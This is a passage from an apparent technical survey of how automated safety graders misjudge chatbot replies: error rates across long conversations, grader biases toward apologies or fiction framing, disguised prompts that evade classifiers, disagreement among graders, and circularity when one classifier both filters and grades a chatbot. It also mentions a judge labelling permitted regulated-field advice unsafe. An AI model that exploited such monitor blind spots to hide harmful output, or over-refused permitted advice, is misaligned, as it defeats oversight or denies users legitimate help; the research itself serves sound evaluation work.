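Correlation of this kind lowers the share of safe conversations that get flagged, because it concentrates the false flags in fewer conversations. With 17 replies and a 3.1% error rate, a safe conversation gets 17 × 0.031 = 0.53 false flags on average, whether or not the errors are independent. The share of safe conversations with at least one false flag is 0.53 divided by the average number of false flags in those conversations. If the errors are independent, that average is about 1.3, which gives the 41%. If flagged conversations had three false flags each, the share would be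 18%. If the grader always flagged either every reply in a safe conversation or none, it would be 3.1%.

An evaluator can measure this by counting the flags in each conversation that people have judged safe. The 41% is a warning about what can happen, but evaluators should not use it to correct a score without this check.

Requiring two flags before a conversation counts as unsafe would also help, reducing the 41% to about 10% if errors are independent. It would help less if false flags come in clusters. It would also let the gym conversation pass, since only one of its replies is unsafe.

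Repetition also affects how often a grader misses harm. If a grader catches 90% of unsafe replies and its misses are independent, it will catch at least one of two unsafe replies 99% of the time. But if it can't detect a certain kind of harm, a conversation with ten examples of that harm is no easier to catch than a conversation with one.

### What length and position do to the grader

So far we have assumed that the error rate is the same for every reply. Some evidence suggests that it changes as a conversation goes on, though most of that evidence is flawed.

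Sheoran and Hao prompted GPT-4.1-mini to sort users' messages into five kinds of medical risk or mark them as benign, giving it the full conversation history with each message. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% on the first message to 48.5% on the fourth. The share of risky messages it marked as benign stayed between 1% and 7%, but the share it put in the wrong risk category rose from 3.7% to 50.0%. A score broken down by category would therefore be badly wrong by the fourth message, while the overall share of flagged messages would hardly change.

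Two thirds of the wrong labels were for the same category, unlicensed practice, which covers questions such as what dose of a drug to take. Sheoran and Hao observe that the users' messages looked more and more like requests for prescriptions. The correct label seems to have always been the category of the opening question. If so, some of these "errors" may accurately describe what the conversation had become.

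All the conversations in this test were hostile, so it doesn't show whether long harmless conversations get more false flags. The classifier wrongly flagged 45 of 100 harmless single messages that were chosen because they resemble dangerous ones.

Conversation length can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that in its version of CoSafe, every unsafe conversation has three user messages and every safe one has one, so a program that only counts messages gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The paper therefore introduces a synthetic benchmark in which every conversation has eight user messages. On that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini as a judge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and the smallest Qwen3Guard all had an AUROC of about 1.0.

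The study then used 972 conversations with three user messages each, which it describes as written by people. Qwen3Guard's AUROC was still 0.997, but Llama Guard 3's was 0.695. This is good evidence that a near-perfect result on synthetic dialogues may not carry over to other data, but weaker evidence about human conversations. The 750 unsafe conversations came from CoSafe and the 222 safe ones from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, so a classifier could separate them partly by style. And according to Mendonça and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote CoSafe's dialogues by expanding single prompts, so most of the set may not have been written by people.

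Matching the lengths didn't remove every giveaway from the synthetic benchmark either. In one part, the unsafe conversations involve gathering details about invented people, while the safe ones are about historical figures such as Marie Curie. One of the study's detectors relies partly on counting names, and it recognized more names in the historical conversations. Its AUROC on this part was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

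A cleaner way to study position is to change one turn and keep the rest the same. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) started with 100 safe spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and used GPT-4o to make a single turn unsafe. Repeating this for each turn, with eight kinds of harm at five levels of severity, produced 24,000 dialogues. Several models then rated the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1.

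Llama 3.1 8B, given transcripts, was the most sensitive judge. Its rating dropped by 0.457 on average even at the severity level that produced the smallest drop, but the size of the drop differed by 0.310 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. For Qwen2-Audio, also given transcripts, the drop was only 0.229, but moving the unsafe turn changed it by just 0.029. An evaluator who wants to compare chatbots fairly might prefer the less sensitive but more consistent judge, because two chatbots that fail equally badly at different points should get similar scores.

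A drawback of the design is that nobody in the dialogue reacts to the unsafe turn. One speaker can say something hateful and the other will carry on talking about cars. The harm is also all in one turn, so the results may not apply to conversations in which it builds up slowly.

All 24,000 of Ivry and Watanabe's dialogues are variants of the same 100, so they calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the 100 originals. Anyone who scores many replies from the same conversation should do something similar, because 1,700 replies from 100 conversations contain less information than 1,700 replies each from a different conversation.

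### Flagging too early or too late

When harm builds up over a conversation, it may be unclear which reply is the unsafe one. Shen and colleagues define the unsafe reply as the first one that gives the user enough information to carry out the harmful aim. Its position is t*, and b is the position of the first reply that a monitor blocks. The monitor is exact if b = t*, early if b is smaller, and too late if b is larger or it never blocks anything. A harmless conversation has no t*, so any block is a false positive.

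They trained a monitor called TurnGate on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity labelled in this way. It reads the history, the user's message and the chatbot's proposed reply before the user sees the reply. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on new conversations from the same source.

| Monitor | Early | Exact | Missed | Harmless conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
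| TurnGate | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9.2% | 12.0% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Under the any-turn rule, early and exact blocks both count as catching the harmful conversation. The model trained on whole-conversation labels would then catch 91.1% of harmful conversations, compared with 82.3% for TurnGate. But most of its blocks come too early, and it stops 39% of harmless conversations. Whole-conversation labels don't mark which reply makes a conversation unsafe, so training on them doesn't teach a model to wait for that reply.

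Shen and colleagues also report scores that give partial credit for early blocks. In one version, the credit is b/t*, so blocking the third reply when the sixth is the harmful one scores 0.5. A stricter version squares the fraction, so the same block scores 0.25. Partial credit makes sense for a gate, because an early block still prevents the harm, although the user loses some help. An early flag is worse for a grader, because it counts against a reply that gave the user too little to do any harm, and a chatbot that would have refused at the sixth reply fails because of the third.

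Llama Guard caught almost nothing, but the comparison favours TurnGate. An automated check decided when the user had enough information, one attack program produced the harmful conversations, and TurnGate was trained on that program's output. Llama Guard was built to find replies that break a content policy, and these conversations were designed so that each reply would look acceptable. Still, Llama Guard received the full history, so a grader that sees the whole conversation can still miss harm spread across several replies.

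### Where the conversations come from

An evaluator also needs a source of user messages. For *SafeDialBench*, Cao and colleagues had people write them in live conversations with GPT-4 and two Chinese chatbots. When they test another chatbot, they give it these conversations as a fixed history and grade its replies. Every chatbot gets the same messages, which makes the comparison fair in one sense. But the history presents another chatbot's replies as the tested chatbot's own, so a chatbot that would have refused at the second exchange has to continue a conversation in which it appears to have already gone along with the user.

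A fixed script also can't respond to what the chatbot says. In Sheoran and Hao's tests, 58.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's fourth replies were unsafe when the user's messages were fixed in advance. The figure was 59.7% when a language model reworded the messages in response to the chatbot but kept the same sequence of tactics, and 78.8% when that language model could choose its own tactics.

A model that plays the user may refuse to write the user's messages. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this role, it refused to write 7.9% of the second messages, 32.2% of the third and 53.9% of the fourth. Their software passed these refusals to the chatbot as if a patient had written them, so Sheoran and Hao treat only the results up to the second reply as valid.

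The simulated user in CompanionSafe has a background, a mood, a reason for talking to the companion, and a harm it tries to elicit. The companion knows only its own character and the conversation so far. The share of unsafe dialogues depends heavily on which model plays the user. On 130 scenarios with three companions, it was 5.13% with GPT-4o mini and 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it exposed the most failures. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means their unsafe rates describe companions under strong pressure rather than in ordinary use.

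Gemini's own safety filter cut off 819 of the 52,000 dialogues in the main test, and Liao and colleagues left these out. The filter stopped 111 of the one-reply dialogues and 262 of the seven-reply dialogues. The excluded dialogues are only 1.6% of the total, but they may well be among the worst.

Liao and colleagues ran all 1,300 scenarios from the beginning at each length, so the seven-reply dialogues are not continuations of the shorter ones. In the seven-reply runs, 28.14% of dialogues were unsafe, and 16.42% of those were marked unsafe at the first reply, or about 4.6% of all dialogues. In the one-reply runs, 9.80% were unsafe. The simulated user may have pressed harder when it had only one chance, or the judge may have cited the clearest failure in a long dialogue and passed over an earlier, milder one. An evaluator who used only the first replies of the long dialogues would therefore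 have reported less than half the unsafe rate of the one-reply test.

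## How graders err, and what the errors do to a chatbot's score

An evaluator who knows how often a grader misses unsafe replies and how often it wrongly flags safe ones can calculate the score a chatbot will get.

Suppose that a share p of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. The grader flags a share Se of these (its sensitivity), which adds p × Se to the measured unsafe rate. It passes a share Sp of the safe replies (its specificity) and wrongly flags the rest, which adds (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The measured rate m is the sum:

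m = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

In the earlier example of a thousand replies, p was 5%, Se was 90% and Sp was 96%, which gives 0.045 + 0.038, or 8.3%. The formula also works for whole conversations if the evaluator measures Se and Sp on whole conversations.

For a real grader, the numbers can come from a human check such as the one in *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). *SARSteer* presents a defence for language models that take spoken input, and measures harmful replies with a 7-billion-parameter judge that others had fine-tuned on human labels. People then read 500 single replies from five of these models without knowing which model wrote a reply, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

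| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to people | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Safe according to people | 43 | 271 | 314 |

The judge's sensitivity is 183 of 186, or 98.4%, and its specificity is 271 of 314, or 86.3%. If a chatbot gave unsafe replies 5% of the time, this judge would report

0.05 × 0.984 + 0.95 × 0.137 = 17.9%.

The measured rate of 17.9% is more than three times the true rate. Only 4.9 of those percentage points come from unsafe replies, and the other 13 come from false flags.

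The formula can also be written as m = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1). The first term is the score of a perfectly safe chatbot, here 13.7%. Because of the second term, each extra point on the true rate adds 0.85 points to the measured rate. A judge that has the same error rates on two chatbots therefore ranks them correctly but slightly shrinks the gap between them. If Se and Sp add up to 1, as they do for a grader that flags at random, the score does not depend on p.

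### When the errors differ between chatbots

In all 43 false flags in Lin and colleagues' check, the model clearly refused, then added harmless text on the same subject, such as legitimate alternatives or the reasons the request was dangerous. The judge apparently reacted to the subject.

A second, hypothetical chatbot is also unsafe 5% of the time, but it refuses in only one sentence. The judge might pass 95% of its safe replies instead of 86.3%. A third hypothetical chatbot has the same brief style but is unsafe twice as often.

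| Chatbot | True unsafe rate | Specificity | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its refusals | 5% | 86.3% | 17.9% |
| Refuses briefly | 5% | 95% | 9.7% |
| Refuses briefly, twice as unsafe | 10% | 95% | 14.3% |

The first two chatbots are equally safe, but the measured rate is almost twice as high for the one that explains itself. That chatbot also ranks below the third, which is actually the least safe. Because the third chatbot replies briefly, its true rate could rise to 13.8% before the two had the same score. Testing more replies would not correct this, because a larger sample reduces only random error. An evaluator who knew the grader's Se and Sp for each chatbot could invert the formula to estimate the true rates, but using the same Se and Sp for all chatbots would leave the ranking wrong.

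The 95% is invented, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's specificity can vary at least this much. On 520 spoken requests adapted from a well-known set of harmful prompts, the judge flagged none of the replies by a model called Kimi-Audio. A judge that wrongly flagged 13.7% of safe replies would have flagged about 71 of the 520 even if all were safe. Part of the difference may come from how Lin and colleagues chose the 500 replies for the human check. The judge had flagged 45% of those, far more than in most of their other tests, and a sample that overrepresents flagged replies makes specificity look too low.

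Because the judge made 43 false flags and only 3 misses, Lin and colleagues treat their measured rates as upper bounds and argue that their defence works, if anything, better than measured. The second claim holds if the judge makes the same errors with and without the defence. But the defence changes how the models refuse. If it makes them refuse more briefly, part of the measured improvement is a drop in false flags. If it produces more refusals with explanations, the real improvement could be larger than they think. They report the human check for all models and conditions together, so readers can't use it to tell which effect occurred.

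### What changes a grader's errors

Politeness can change a grader's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which of two replies is safer. In the first test, the two replies differed in only one superficial way. For instance, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Both replies contain the tweets, so the judge should call a tie, even though one reply begins by apologizing and saying that it cannot respond.

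Most of the judges preferred the apologetic copy to the original, by a net margin (the share of wins minus the share of losses) of up to 98 percentage points. The apology had the largest effect on GPT-4 Turbo. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

The 98% figure overstates the effect of an apology in practice, because the judge had almost nothing else to choose by. In a second, more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared replies from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points, which would often be enough to change which of two similar chatbots looks safer. The order of the replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second reply. An evaluator can cancel much of the order effect by running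 every comparison in both orders, but this doesn't remove the effect of a chatbot's habit of apologizing, because the apologies appear in both.

These judges compared pairs of single-turn replies, so the results do not translate directly into sensitivity and specificity, but they suggest that a judge may miss more unsafe replies from a chatbot that apologizes a lot. Lin and colleagues' judge made the opposite error, flagging safe replies that began with a refusal. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a given style always helps or always hurts a chatbot's score.

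The judges that agreed most with people were not always the least affected by such changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how this could happen. If 80% of the safe replies in a human-labelled dataset contained an apology, a judge could often agree with people just by checking for apologies. It would then misjudge a chatbot that apologizes and complies anyway.

The form of an answer can matter even more than its tone. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Two chatbots, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, each supplied 900 single-turn replies to 100 harmful requests presented in nine ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the reference, though Bin Safi does not treat its labels as the truth.

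Gemini found 41 compliant replies to requests framed as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognized none of them, while gpt-oss-20b recognized 37. Bin Safi attributes this to the rubric, which describes evasive replies as ones that deflect into fiction, educational overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail. A story that contains real instructions fits the first part of this description, and the small graders seem to have applied only that part. Qwen3 8B recognized only 34% of all compliant replies, but it recognized 21 of the 30 that came from a more direct kind of attack. A chatbot that puts its harmful answers into stories could therefore look much safer than one that gives the same information plainly.

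Graders can also miss harm in the situations where chatbots produce it most often. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce C-SafeQA, a benchmark of risky Chinese queries with single-turn replies from four chatbots. They rewrote 538 queries using 21 kinds of disguise and had seven safety classifiers grade the replies. The chatbots did worst on two disguises that hide a message in ordinary-looking text, where an average of 91% and 70% of replies were unsafe. Depending on the classifier, the graders caught 1.3% to 26.4% of the unsafe replies on the first disguise and 0.7% to 13.8% on the second. A chatbot that fails mostly on these two would score much better than one that fails just as often in ways the classifiers recognize.

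Yang and colleagues also cite *Know Thy Judge* (2025), in which Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that a judge's rate of missed harm can change with the style of the output, the kind of data it grades, and attacks on the judge itself. Only the attacks are deliberate, since a chatbot that always apologizes, for example, may just have learned to be polite.

A grader's errors can also depend on subject matter and language. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges assess answers to questions in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labelling most of the English answers unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice. This is more a stricter rule than a mistake, but if the evaluator's taxonomy allows the advice, it affects a chatbot's score like any other false flag. After Google Translate had converted the exchanges into five other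 languages, Haiku's safety verdicts overlapped by only 80% across the six versions. A chatbot could therefore get a different score in Hindi than in English for the same answers, although translation mistakes may explain some of the difference.

### How far scores differ between graders

We can calculate from Yang and colleagues' results how far seven graders would disagree about the same chatbots. Among the replies to disguised queries, 35,043 have a definite reference label, and 7,040 of these (20.1%) are unsafe. The last column of the table applies the formula to the error rates Yang and colleagues report. They count Qwen3Guard twice because its "controversial" label can mean either safe or unsafe.

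| Grader | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24.0% |
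| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 63.8% |

No grader is best on both kinds of error. YuFeng-XGuard catches the most unsafe replies, but it wrongly flags about four times as many safe ones as WildGuard. WildGuard, however, misses more than three quarters of the unsafe replies. PolyGuard performs poorly on this data, flagging safe replies more often than unsafe ones.

YuFeng-XGuard misses over a third of the unsafe replies, and 44% of its flags are wrong. Its measured unsafe rate of 22.7% is still close to the true 20.1%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this unsafe rate. If a chatbot were unsafe only 5% of the time, and the grader missed the same share of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged the same share of safe ones, the measured rate would be 15.0%, three times the true rate. An evaluator should therefore not trust a grader just because its overall rate matches the human one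 on some test set.

These figures depend on reference labels, most of which came from language models. Three models labelled every reply, and a fourth settled the cases where they disagreed. Experts then checked samples, from 20% of the unanimous cases to 80% of those where all three models gave different labels. A mistake that all three models made would therefore usually have gone uncorrected.

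Some of the graders' "errors" are also disagreements about policy. In one example, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses warnings about it. The chatbot translates it accurately. Under Yang and colleagues' policy, the reply is unsafe because it repeats the harmful message without correcting it. YuFeng-XGuard classified it as safe, and many people would agree. The low sensitivities in the table therefore partly measure how far each grader's taxonomy differs from C-SafeQA's.

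Differences in taxonomy explain less of the spread in Bin Safi's experiment, because all eight graders had the same rubric. Their estimates of Qwen2.5 7B's compliance rate still ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

| Grader | Compliance, Qwen2.5 7B | Compliance, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
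| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

The small graders at the top of the table have the opposite problem to Lin and colleagues' judge. If Gemini's labels are correct, Llama 3.1 8B has a specificity of 99.9% on Qwen2.5's replies but recognized only 8 of 152 compliant replies, a sensitivity of 5.3%. By the formula, this grader would give a measured rate of about 5% to a chatbot that complied with every request. A developer who used it to test an ineffective defence could conclude that the defence works.

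Two of the small graders belong to the same model families as the chatbots, but both also missed most of the compliance by the other chatbot, so shared family does not explain the result. Size alone does not explain it either, because gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The graders that avoided the problem were either larger or wrote out their reasoning before giving a label. Bin Safi suspects that requiring a one-word answer makes small models rely on surface cues, but did not test this directly.

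Even without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate for Qwen2.5 is about twice the lowest. The higher figures may be closer to the truth. Human labels on a sample of the replies implied compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen2.5 and 28.2% for Gemma 3, while Gemini's labels on the same replies gave 16.5% and 14.9%.

All eight graders also rated Gemma 3 as safer than Qwen2.5, while the people found almost no difference. The graders may have created this ranking themselves, perhaps because almost half of Gemma's compliant replies were written as historical accounts, which some graders tended to label evasive. But after weighting, the human sample was equivalent to only about 59 replies for Qwen2.5 and 33 for Gemma 3, so the people could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

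### Graders that agree and are still wrong

Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of Gemma 3's 900 replies as compliance, and its labels matched Gemini's on 78.0% of them. That is only slightly more than the 71.6% a program would have matched by labelling every reply a refusal, since Gemini labelled 71.6% of the replies as refusals.

Bin Safi recommends publishing how many replies got each label, which requires no extra work or human labels. If a table showed hundreds of evasive replies and no compliant ones, most readers would look at the evasive ones.

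A grader's consistency with itself can be misleading. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the judge Command A gave matching safety verdicts across six languages 98.67% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same label will look consistent whether or not it responds to what the answers contain.

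The most extensive evidence against relying on agreement between graders comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). It tested four open chatbots in single-turn exchanges on 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, using five methods to get them to comply, from asking repeatedly to automated attacks. A fine-tuned judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled replies that scored above 0.5.

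The human labels cover 6,642 replies. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired workers, who had to pass a short quiz, to label the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95%. Labels ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or higher counted as harmful. Labellers judged whether the chatbot was complying, not whether its answer would work, so broken malicious code could still count as harmful.

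By these labels, 1,437 replies were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged more than three quarters of them. (Schwinn and colleagues report that 78% were harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts give the reverse. They probably swapped the percentages, since they also report that replies become rarer as the harmfulness score rises.)

They then tested four other graders (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) on 2,746 of the replies. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the graders did only slightly better than that on average. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier got 45% right for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Both results used the same grader and the same attack, so the difference came from the chatbots' replies, much like the difference in specificity in the invented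 example above.

Changing the cut-off would not have fixed this. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, JailJudge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

To measure agreement, Schwinn and colleagues let q be the share of graders that call a reply harmful and calculate

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The agreement score is 1 if the graders are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. With four graders, a three-to-one split gives 0.19. Graders did not tend to be more accurate on requests with higher scores, so agreement was not a good sign of accuracy. On several requests, the graders were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

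The graders' mistakes also overlapped. One grader was right on 54% of replies overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. If its errors were independent of theirs, the second figure would also be near 54%. Because the graders tend to be wrong on the same replies, taking a majority vote would help little.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest dropping the requests that graders find hardest. Keeping the 41 easiest of the 100 raised the graders' average accuracy to 70%. The remaining scores are more trustworthy, but the evaluation no longer tests how chatbots respond to the other 59 requests, some of which may involve harms that matter more.

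An important limit of the near-chance result is that people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Suppose one grader scores 10,000 safe replies and wrongly flags 500. A second grader passes the other 9,500, most of them plain refusals, and half of the 500. The second grader's specificity is 97.5% over all the replies, but it would appear to be 50% if people labelled only the 500. Schwinn and colleagues' sample is unusually hard for the same reason, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless reply in it.

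The selection excludes any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot show how many of those the other graders would have caught. It also does not show that graders are close to guessing on ordinary conversations, where most safe replies are much easier to recognize.

In a test of attacks, though, an attack usually counts as successful if the grader flags any of the replies it produces. One of the five attacks can collect up to 10,000 replies per request, so false flags add up as they do in long conversations under the any-turn rule, but on a much larger scale.

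Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false flags by multiplying each attack's success rate by the grader's precision on that attack. In one comparison, the attack with the most replies went from the highest success rate to the lowest, which means the graders' errors had reversed the ranking of the attacks. The corrected rates may be too low for some attacks, because the correction removes false flags but does not add back harmful replies that the grader missed.

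## When the same classifier filters the chatbot and grades it

When a grader is connected to the chatbot it grades, the chatbot's unsafe replies may tend to be the ones the grader misses. This circularity takes three forms. The grader can be part of the tested system, as when a company filters its chatbot with Llama Guard and then uses Llama Guard to measure the filtered chatbot's safety. The grader and the system can share a source, such as training labels, a teacher model or a base model. Developers can also optimize the system against the grader, such as by using its verdicts as a reward in training.

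*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automatic way to grade written reports, warns that circularity can arise by accident when a system and its evaluator use the same language model or similar prompts. The effect can be very large. In *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026), classifiers that assigned detailed subjects to scientific documents had an F1 of about 0.54 on labels from the same process that supplied their training labels, but about 0.03 on independent labels.

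### Older names for the problem

Medical researchers call the problem incorporation bias. Suppose they test how well a hand X-ray predicts that a broken finger will need surgery by checking whether the patient had surgery. The surgeons looked at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so it helped determine the answer it is tested against. This example comes from *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, which criticizes the police studies in its title for using the same sobriety test as both the test and the reference for impairment. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, incorporation bias makes a test's sensitivity and specificity look too high.

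The bias can also distort comparisons. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker used to detect infections in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference diagnosis depended partly on a competing test, such as the C-reactive protein test. This favors the competing test, so procalcitonin may look worse than it is. A chatbot without a gate is at the same disadvantage when compared with one that uses the grader as its gate.

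Psychometricians call a related problem criterion contamination. A company might check a hiring test by comparing new hires' scores with their managers' ratings a year later. If the managers know the scores, the scores may influence their ratings, and the test will seem to predict performance better than it does.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) cites a study of language models that predict depression from interviews. Models given the diagnostic interview did better than models given a life-history interview, but the diagnostic interview had determined the score they were predicting. The advantage did not extend to predicting scores on a separate questionnaire that the patients filled in themselves.

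### An experiment from document search

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists circularity first among the recurring mistakes ("tropes") in evaluations that use language models. It demonstrates the problem with data from a 2024 document search competition in which both people and UMBRELA, an LLM judge, graded how relevant documents were to each query.

The researchers first compared people's grades with UMBRELA's on the 60 best systems. The two sets of grades ranked about 8% of pairs of systems in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.84 (the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order). They then sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, which made UMBRELA part of every system, and compared the two sets of grades again.

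The share of system pairs that the human and UMBRELA grades ranked in opposite order rose to 18%, and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44, with 28% of pairs in opposite order. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human grades.

Sorting by UMBRELA's grades had also improved the systems according to the human grades. A developer would therefore be right to add UMBRELA to a search system, but wrong to believe the 0.95. One team in the competition had already built an LLM evaluator into its system, which scored 0.81 by UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 by the human ones.

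A gate can likewise make a chatbot safer, though by less than the score indicates. No comparable experiment on a chatbot's own safety gate seems to have been published, but we can calculate how large the effect would be.

### What the gate lets through

Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 replies and 100 of them are unsafe. A gate reads each draft and replaces the ones it flags with a fixed refusal. It misses 20% of the unsafe drafts, so 20 reach users and the true unsafe rate is 2.0%. A grader that also misses 20% of unsafe drafts then reads the 1,000 replies that users saw. For simplicity, neither classifier flags any safe text.

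If the grader's misses are independent of the gate's, it catches 80% of the 20 unsafe replies, or 16, and reports an unsafe rate of 1.6%. If the grader is the same classifier as the gate, it misses all 20 and reports 0%.

Most pairs of classifiers fall somewhere in between. Their overlap can be expressed as φ, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each classifier misses a share m of the unsafe drafts, the share that both miss is

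m² + φm(1 − m).

The gate lets through a share m of the unsafe drafts, so the share that gets through and is then caught by the grader is

m − [m² + φm(1 − m)] = m(1 − m)(1 − φ).

| φ | Unsafe drafts both miss | Unsafe replies the grader catches | Measured unsafe rate | True unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 16 of 20 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 of 20 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 (same classifier) | 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 2.0% |

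At φ = 0.5, the grader would catch 80% of this chatbot's unsafe replies without the gate but only 40% with it, because the gate has already removed most of the replies the grader would have caught. An evaluator who measured the grader's sensitivity on unfiltered replies would therefore overestimate how well it works on the filtered chatbot.

The 0% in the last row does not depend on how good the classifier is. If it missed 90 of the 100 unsafe drafts, the true unsafe rate would be 9%, but the measured rate would still be 0%. False positives would not change the measured rate either, because the gate would already have replaced any safe draft that the classifier flags.

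In practice, the result may be slightly above zero. The evaluator might use a lower cut-off than the gate, but this would reveal only replies that scored between the two cut-offs. The grader might also read more of the conversation than the gate did. A gate that read only the last request and reply in the gym conversation would probably have passed the note, while the same classifier might flag it after reading the whole transcript. Reading more helps when the gate lacked context, but not when the classifier cannot recognize that kind of harm at all.

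Long conversations make the problem worse because a user can try again after a block. If the chatbot drafts an unsafe reply every time and the gate misses 20% of them independently, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the gate's classifier then grades each delivered reply in the same way, it will mark every conversation as safe.

Circularity can also reverse the ranking of two chatbots. Suppose a second chatbot has no gate but is unsafe 1% of the time. The grader would rate it 0.8% unsafe and the chatbot that uses the grader as its gate 0% unsafe, although the second chatbot is actually unsafe half as often. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed a similar pattern for medical tests. The estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated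 strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not.

The two classifiers may also miss different amounts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the gate misses a share m₁ and the grader a share m₂, both miss

m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

In this case φ cannot reach 1. If the gate misses 20% and the grader 10%, φ is at most 0.67, which it reaches when the gate misses everything that the grader misses. Even then, the grader would catch half of the unsafe replies that get through and report a rate of 1.0%. A grader that misses less than the gate therefore always catches some of the unsafe replies that get through, however much their errors overlap.

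Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that developers who combine several filters usually assume, without measuring it, that the filters fail on different inputs. Evaluators make the same assumption when they treat a second classifier as an independent check on the one that filters the chatbot.

### Different names, similar mistakes

A grader can be nearly the same classifier as the filter even if it has a different name. Aegis Guard, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, and *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes their behaviour as very similar. A company that filtered its chatbot with Llama Guard and graded it with Aegis Guard would probably get a score close to the one Llama Guard would give.

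Choosing a grader from a different vendor does not solve the problem by itself. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two replies and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the average correlation was 0.56 on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Across all the leading models tested on RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

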